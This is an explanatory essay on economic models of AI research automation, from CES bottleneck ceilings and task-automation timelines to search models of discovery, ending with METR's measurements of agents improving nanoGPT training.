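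If AI does all the other tasks in unlimited quantity, only the new term remains, and capacity can't exceed (1/θ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its current level, where θ is the share of research spending that currently goes to experiments. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 37 if that share is 10%, 4.2 if it is 40%, and 1.9 if it is two-thirds. This is the same ceiling as for unlimited labor with fixed compute, and automating the last human task doesn't raise it.

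Aghion and colleagues derive a similar bound for a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but can't improve the others. Output is then limited by the tasks it can't improve, even if machines do all of them.

An explosion would therefore need a third condition. Suppose that better software raises the number of experiments each chip can run as A^δ, and that redesign shrinks the share of tasks that need experiments as A^(−κ). The condition is

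λ(δ + κ/(1−σ)) > β

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, and no gain in experiments per chip, redesign would have to remove about 20% of the remaining experimental tasks each time technology doubles. If experiments per chip rise with the square root of technology (δ = 0.5), removing about 9% would be enough. If redesign removes no tasks and experiments per chip do not rise, the third condition fails for any positive β, even though the return on capability is 3.45.

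The sketch uses the same σ throughout, though thinking may substitute for experiments more or less easily than one kind of thinking substitutes for another. Any σ below 1 still gives a ceiling. Adding the third condition could only reduce the 49%, by an amount that depends on δ and κ, which have no good estimates.

### What becomes of the last tasks

Other models differ mainly in how they treat the tasks that are hardest to automate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, people always do some of them. Thomas Kwa wrote it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. The model assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other and that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do. So if AI does a share f of the tasks, human labor counts for 1/(1−f) times as much. The formula is the same as in the waiting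 example, but here the scarce resource is human labor.

The automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching but never reaching 100%. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of the tasks by 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of that year), so labor counts for 100 times as much as it would without AI. This makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast, because labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor exponent that is at most 0.35 and, by the note's ranges, could be as low as about 0.1. METR finds that growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labor does.

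The forecast therefore depends on more chips. With chips fixed, there would be no explosion even under the most favorable values in METR's ranges. Each doubling of software efficiency would shrink the remaining human tasks by at most 37%, which would speed up research by at most 18%. But the next doubling would take at least 23% more research, so growth would slow. Kwa chose deliberately conservative assumptions and left out research taste, which accounts for much of the acceleration in the AI Futures Model.

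In the main simulation of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI does all software research, so no tasks there are left to automate, while automation in other sectors reaches only 5%. A singularity follows within six years because discoveries in one field raise the productivity of research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. The second of these feedback loops means the result is not a software intelligence explosion, which by definition holds chips fixed.

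They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. That agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, which depends on the speed of automation rather than the share of tasks already automated. If that share stayed at 5%, Tadepalli's formula implies that unlimited AI labor would raise research by at most 14% in sectors where tasks are complements.

Jones and Tonetti expect the last tasks to hold back growth for decades. They call such tasks weak links, because output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows. They use a σ of 0.3 for tasks across the whole economy. At that value, making AI infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth, if the people who had done those tasks didn't move to others. If AI did 95% of the economy's tasks without limit but could never do the rest, output would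 rise only 3.6-fold.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In one, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. In another, machines take over every task by some date, and growth explodes. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. They construct examples of this third future in which growth explodes and others in which it stays finite. When they calibrate the model to the history of American business, the three futures look the same for the next 75 years, and growth in the middle case reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes can become infinite, but not until around 2060.

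The simulations behind these dates use λ = 1 and β = 3, which come from data on the whole economy and imply a return to research of one-third, far below most estimates for software. The dates therefore aren't forecasts for AI software. With a return this low, much of the slow growth comes from ideas getting harder to find, and it would remain even if tasks substituted for each other more easily.

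However, Jones and Tonetti's historical results support the emphasis on the range of tasks. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have made little difference. In Tadepalli's terms, capability limited the economy more than efficiency did, whereas he finds that efficiency is the tighter constraint in AI research today. The 87% figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic."

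No one knows which AI research tasks will be automated last. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI learns to make these choices better than people, Tadepalli's model counts the improvement as efficiency. The model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

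Under Cobb-Douglas, the last tasks lose their importance. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity then requires only that machines do a large enough share of the tasks in production and research, because abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work without limit. (Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one.)

### Why a 26% share isn't a speedup

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one.

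The figure is far below what Tadepalli's task lengths would suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. On Tadepalli's curve, tasks of up to 16 hours make up about 88% of the work. Some of the gap is definitional, since people may still lead work that Claude could lead. Tadepalli also uses only the growth rate of the automated share, not its level, but the growth rates differ too. From February to August, the share of work that people led fell from about 99% to 74%, or about 0.6 log points a year, compared with 2.5 in Tadepalli's calibration. Using Anthropic's rate would reduce the return on capability from 3.45 to about 0.8. Six months at the start of automation are a weak basis for a trend, and the rate may be rising, but the capability condition looks less certain to hold than the simulations suggest.

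By the formula 1/(1−f), the 26% gives a speedup of 1.35 if Claude's share of the work takes no time and the staff move to the rest. If Claude leads tasks at the same pace as the people who used to lead them, and those people now supervise full-time, there could be almost no speedup. With unlimited AI labor and σ = 0.61, the same 26% could raise research capacity 2.2-fold.

Weighting tasks by how staff currently spend their time creates another problem. A task that people have handed over completely gets almost no weight, so the measure undercounts successful automation. Baumol's fast-improving industries shrink as a share of the economy in a similar way.

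AI also changes what work a company does, which is why a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI. Kwa considers the possibility that much of the new code at Anthropic is low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Suppose a company used to do 100 units of work, and AI now adds 35 units, each worth a tenth as much. AI then does 26% of the work, but the value of the output has risen by only 3.5%.

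The share can also understate the effect of AI, because it counts work that Claude leads and may miss much of the help Claude gives with work that people lead. A single percentage also doesn't show whether Claude is leading the choice of research directions or mostly the engineering.

Finally, even a correct figure for labor has to be converted into a speedup of research as a whole. Kwa guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that each worker would have to be sped up about five times. Anthropic stated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which implies about 40 times. If the relationship is Cobb-Douglas, 1.35 times the labor would make research between 6% and 18% faster. Lifland and colleagues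 derived a gain of 70% from METR's October assessment. Two months of improvement might explain a little of that difference, and much of the rest may come from work that people still lead with Claude's help.

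## Modeling discovery as search

Formulas that convert labor into progress treat research as an amount, with an exponent that determines how much progress each additional unit brings. In search models, researchers propose candidate ideas, most of them bad, and keep those that improve on what they already have. The exponent then depends on how common good ideas are.

### Drawing ideas and keeping the best

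In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of techniques and counts as an invention only if it beats every earlier draw.

The chance that a new idea beats all earlier ones is the same for any distribution. If researchers have drawn 100 ideas, each is equally likely to be the best, so the hundredth had a 1% chance of setting a record. The thousandth has a 0.1% chance. The number of inventions, or record-setting ideas, in a year is therefore roughly the number of new ideas divided by the number drawn so far. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, the total number of ideas eventually grows 4% a year too, and the yearly number of inventions stays constant.

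A constant number of inventions produces steady growth only if the average invention is always the same percentage improvement. The working-paper version, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. A draw from it exceeds x with probability x^(−k), so among ideas that beat the current best, the share that are at least twice as good is always 2^(−k).

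The best of N draws then grows as N^(1/k). In the Jones equation with λ = 1, efficiency grows as cumulative research raised to the power r, the return to research, so k is the idea difficulty β and r is 1/k. The share of improvements that are at least twofold therefore rises with r. It is 12.5% at r = 1/3, the value Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy. It is 50% at r = 1 and 69% at r = 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models.

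That last figure doesn't look much like AI research, where Gundlach and colleagues found that most single components improved efficiency less than twofold. The difference may be partly because software has many parts, just as Kortum's economy has many products, so a large improvement in one part improves the whole only slightly. An r above 1 also requires either a distribution with an infinite average, which Kortum excludes by assumption, or discoveries that improve the pool from which later ideas come. Kortum mentions such spillovers but leaves them for later work.

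### How the tail sets the returns

Other distributions give quite different returns. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) derives a rule for them. The best of N draws lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds, so setting the chance of exceeding x equal to 1/N and solving for x shows how the best draw grows with N. For an exponential tail, e^(−x) = 1/N gives x = ln N.

| Distribution | Best of N grows like | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Draws needed to double the best of 1,000 |
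|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 2 | √N | 32 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln N), roughly | 22 | 116 | about 13,000 |
| Exponential | ln N | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| Normal | √(2 ln N), roughly | 3.1 | 4.8 | about 3 billion |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.999 | 0.999999 | impossible |

If the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail, drawing ten times as many ideas always multiplies the quality of the best one by the same factor. If it has an exponential tail, drawing ten times as many always adds the same amount to the quality of the best one. If quality is bounded, researchers soon have nearly the best idea that exists, and further search adds almost nothing.

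Which row applies depends on the scale of measurement. If software efficiency has a Pareto tail, its logarithm has an exponential tail. The same ideas therefore fall under the first row when researchers measure efficiency and under the third when they use a capability index that behaves like the logarithm of efficiency. Exponential and normal tails on the same scale, however, reflect a real difference in how rare good ideas are.

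### Combining old ideas into new ones

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones. The economist Matt Clancy gives an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of them are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. Growth looks unremarkable for a while, but the sixth round has about 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million.

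If each test costs $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would cover 21 million tests a year. The supply of ideas limits progress through the sixth round, but from the seventh on the limit is the testing budget, and more untested pairs make no difference. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing them into usable form.

Jones uses combinations for a different purpose, to get steady growth without a Pareto tail. If the number of draws grows exponentially and the tail is exponential, the best technique improves by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. But suppose each technique is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. There are 2^N recipes, and the best of them grows like

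ln(2^N) = N ln 2

If researchers expand the list of ingredients by 3% a year, productivity also grows by 3% a year. With normally distributed recipes, productivity grows half as fast, and with lognormally distributed ones, its growth keeps accelerating.

Patent counts help distinguish the two theories. Kortum's theory implies a constant flow of patents, and the number granted to US inventors was about 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985. Under Jones's theory, each new record is a small step, so steady growth needs more and more of them. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Changes in patent law probably explain part of the rise, but Jones also finds growth in academic publications and in a measure of breakthrough patents designed to be less sensitive to the law.

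N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, which quickly becomes too many to evaluate one by one. With just 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Jones argues that researchers can discard bad combinations almost instantly, as chess grandmasters discard bad moves, and need to spend time only on the few that are truly new. Clancy points out that if every recipe took real resources to check, the number of checks could grow only exponentially, and progress would slow down. Jones also assumes that recipes sharing most of their ingredients are no more alike in value than any others. Without that assumption there would be fewer independent draws, although Jones expects the result to hold if the similarity fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

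### One test and many candidates

In AI research, proposing and screening ideas mostly takes labor, while testing them mostly takes compute. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly separate generating questions, ideas and designs from testing in science generally. They describe AI as a tool that helps scientists search, for instance by ranking molecules so that a laboratory tests the most promising first.

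A small example shows what free labor is worth when tests are scarce. Suppose a company has enough compute to test one new training method, and its AI researchers can propose N candidates at no cost. The candidates' true values are normally distributed. The researchers score every candidate, and the scores have a correlation c with the true values. A candidate that scores one standard deviation above average is then worth, on average, c standard deviations more than the average candidate. If the company tests the candidate with the highest score, its expected gain is

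c × (average highest score among N candidates)

The average highest score is about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and 4.9 for a million. (These are a little above the typical values in the first table, because the highest score is sometimes exceptionally high.)

| Accuracy of judgment, c | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
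| 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Raising the accuracy of judgment from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the gain as much as having a thousand times as many candidates. Accuracy multiplies the whole gain, much as research taste does in the AI Futures Model.

The gain has no ceiling, whereas a CES function with complements always has one when compute is fixed. Labor's output elasticity falls toward zero in both cases, but here it falls too slowly, roughly as 1/(2 ln N), to create a ceiling. In practice the difference is modest, because going from 1,000 candidates to a trillion little more than doubles the gain.

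Additional compute raises the expected gain much more than additional candidates do. If the company can test the ten best-scoring candidates out of 1,000 and keep the winner, its expected gain at c = 0.5 is about 2.7, compared with 2.4 from testing only the best-scoring candidate out of a million. Testing the ten best-scoring candidates out of a million raises the gain to 3.6.

The example is too optimistic about free labor in at least two ways. First, copies of one AI model tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variation in value is common to everything a model proposes, the expected gain from 1,000 candidates falls from 3.2 to 2.3, even with perfect judgment. Second, the researchers may occasionally overrate a method wildly, which would give their errors a heavier tail than the true values. With enough candidates, the highest score would then almost always come from such an error,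 and the expected gain would fall back toward zero as the list grows.

In another way, the model is too pessimistic. A company that runs many tests in sequence learns from each one, so its judgment improves, and labor spent interpreting old results can raise c. The company can also keep several improvements, not just the best one, if they don't interfere with each other.

### Low apples and high apples

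Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat improvements as a stock that researchers gradually use up. An algorithm is like an apple tree. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent is cheaper but can reach only the low ones. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

h e^(−p_H x_H − p_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−p_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples within reach, per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents are picking, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

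For example, let a unit of spending be the cost of one week of human work. Suppose people find 1% of the remaining apples per unit, while agents find low apples 100 times as fast but can reach only 4% of the tree.

| Spending, in human weeks | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| 52 | 4.0% | 41% |

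After four weeks, agents and people have made equal progress, so one could reasonably equate the agents' output with a month of human work. But a second month of agent work adds almost nothing, because the agents have already made the discoveries within their reach. Running the agents twice therefore doesn't replace two people, or one person working for two months.

A company would do best to spend on agents first, then switch to people once another dollar spent on agents brings no more than a dollar spent on people. In this example, it should switch after spending the equivalent of about 1.4 weeks of people's work, well before the agents stall. The agents have then picked 3.0% of the apples, which would have taken people 3.1 weeks, so the company saves the cost of 1.7 weeks. After that, people again pick 1% of the remaining apples each week. Each new model that reaches higher brings another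 jump, but Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth because companies release models often.

In most models of AI research, AI either makes people permanently more productive or adds researchers who can do everything people do. These models also describe the state of software with one number, its efficiency. In the apple-picking model, two equally efficient programs can offer an agent very different opportunities, depending on who improved them. People pick low and high apples alike, so their earlier work doesn't change the share of the remaining apples that an agent can reach, while earlier work by agents reduces it. A measurement of how many weeks of human work an agent is worth therefore depends on whether other agents have already worked on the problem.

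### When agents raise their own reach

If the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them can make the next agent taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation picks everything it can reach, and that each additional apple raises the next generation's reach by a fixed amount b. (They write β for this, which has nothing to do with idea difficulty.) With f as the density of apples around the agent's current reach, they give the condition for self-sustaining progress as

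b × f > 1

If b × f = 1.2, each generation's gain in reach is 20% larger than the last. If apples are sparser higher up and the product falls to 0.9, each gain is 10% smaller than the last. Progress can therefore accelerate through one part of the tree and stall in the next.

The model's equations imply that the condition is too lenient while agents are below human level, because people have already picked some of the apples just above the agents' reach. If people have picked half of them, a taller agent finds only half as many new ones, so b × f has to exceed 2. The simple condition applies once agents can reach apples that people can't.

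### Evidence from agents at work

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, let an agent improve the training of a small language model in a project called autoresearch. Each test was a training run of about five minutes on one chip. Over roughly two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand and called them real, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Most were adjustments to settings. Changing the random seed also helped, but only by luck.

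AI systems can be compared with people on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty contrast two contributions from AI systems, which each saved about 1%, with Muon, a training method that people invented for the competition and that cut the time by 21%. Muon has since spread to much larger models.

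These cases fit a model in which agents pick the low apples, but they don't show where the agents would have stalled. Cunningham and Shetty estimate only loosely how much agents can add before they stall, giving about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) offers broader support for such a limit. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

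METR (2026) found in a June progress report that when progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. Cunningham and Shetty likewise expect agents to find more improvements in prompting and in the software around a model than in pretraining, where tests are expensive.

### Expenditure horizons

In July 2026 METR measured the expenditure horizon of agents, which is the budget at which an agent and people achieve equal improvement. Above that budget, the agent falls behind. In the example with apples, the horizon is the cost of four weeks of human work.

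METR first estimated the cost of people's improvements to nanoGPT. Two prolific contributors recalled working 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup. Using this and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each.

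The agents' best scores were inflated because training times vary from run to run. The fastest of hundreds of variants owes its time partly to luck, just as the highest score in the screening example is partly error. When METR repeated the measurements, all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The competition's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of those gains came from changes worth adopting, since some changes worked only for the exact loss target.

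| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the estimate for people. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point should be more stable than the dollar figure. For Opus 4.8, the improvement is stable across the two higher costs, at 1.3% and 1.4%, but drops to 0.12% at $1,000. The measure also stops working once agents are better than people at every budget.

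Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In terms of the screening example, agents made up for having weaker judgment than people by running more tests. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. METR blames part of the waste on its own setup, which gave agents constant access to 32 chips. Still, the agents' additional labor used more compute, whereas many arguments about abundant AI labor assume that additional thinking saves it.

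It's less clear that the agents reached a limit. For the newer models, METR reports gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. An exponential tail would produce this pattern, because each doubling of the number of ideas tried would add the same amount. In the apple-picking model, the gains should eventually stop. Six runs of up to $10,000 can't show whether the gains would continue slowly or level off.

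Surprisingly, as training time fell from three minutes to about one and a half, each 1% improvement kept taking people about the same amount of labor, as the apple-picking model assumes for people. In the Jones equation, this would put β near zero, far below most estimates for other technologies. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out most of the outside research behind borrowed ideas. By the AI model's estimate, original improvements took about eight times as much effort per 1% as borrowed ones.

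### When discoveries grow new apples

METR concludes that autonomous agents have had little effect on nanoGPT so far, but agents may help much more by working with people. Neither METR's measurements nor the apple-picking model covers such collaboration. The model also leaves out compute shortages and assumes that neither people nor agents can direct their search toward the parts of the tree where most apples remain.

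Its most important simplification is probably the fixed stock of apples. In Weitzman's model, every useful idea creates new combinations to try. The invention of Muon, for instance, gave agents new settings to tune. Suppose every two improvements people make bring one new improvement within the agents' reach. Agents would then add 50% to the pace of progress for as long as people kept working. A company would see a lasting speedup instead of a single jump, even if its agents never got better.

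METR could distinguish these possibilities by running an agent on nanoGPT until it stalls, waiting for people to set another dozen records from that point, and running the same agent again. If the stock is fixed, the agent should find almost nothing the second time. When METR started newer models from a record set in 2024, some of their improvements came from memory of later records. Using an unchanged agent would also avoid this problem.
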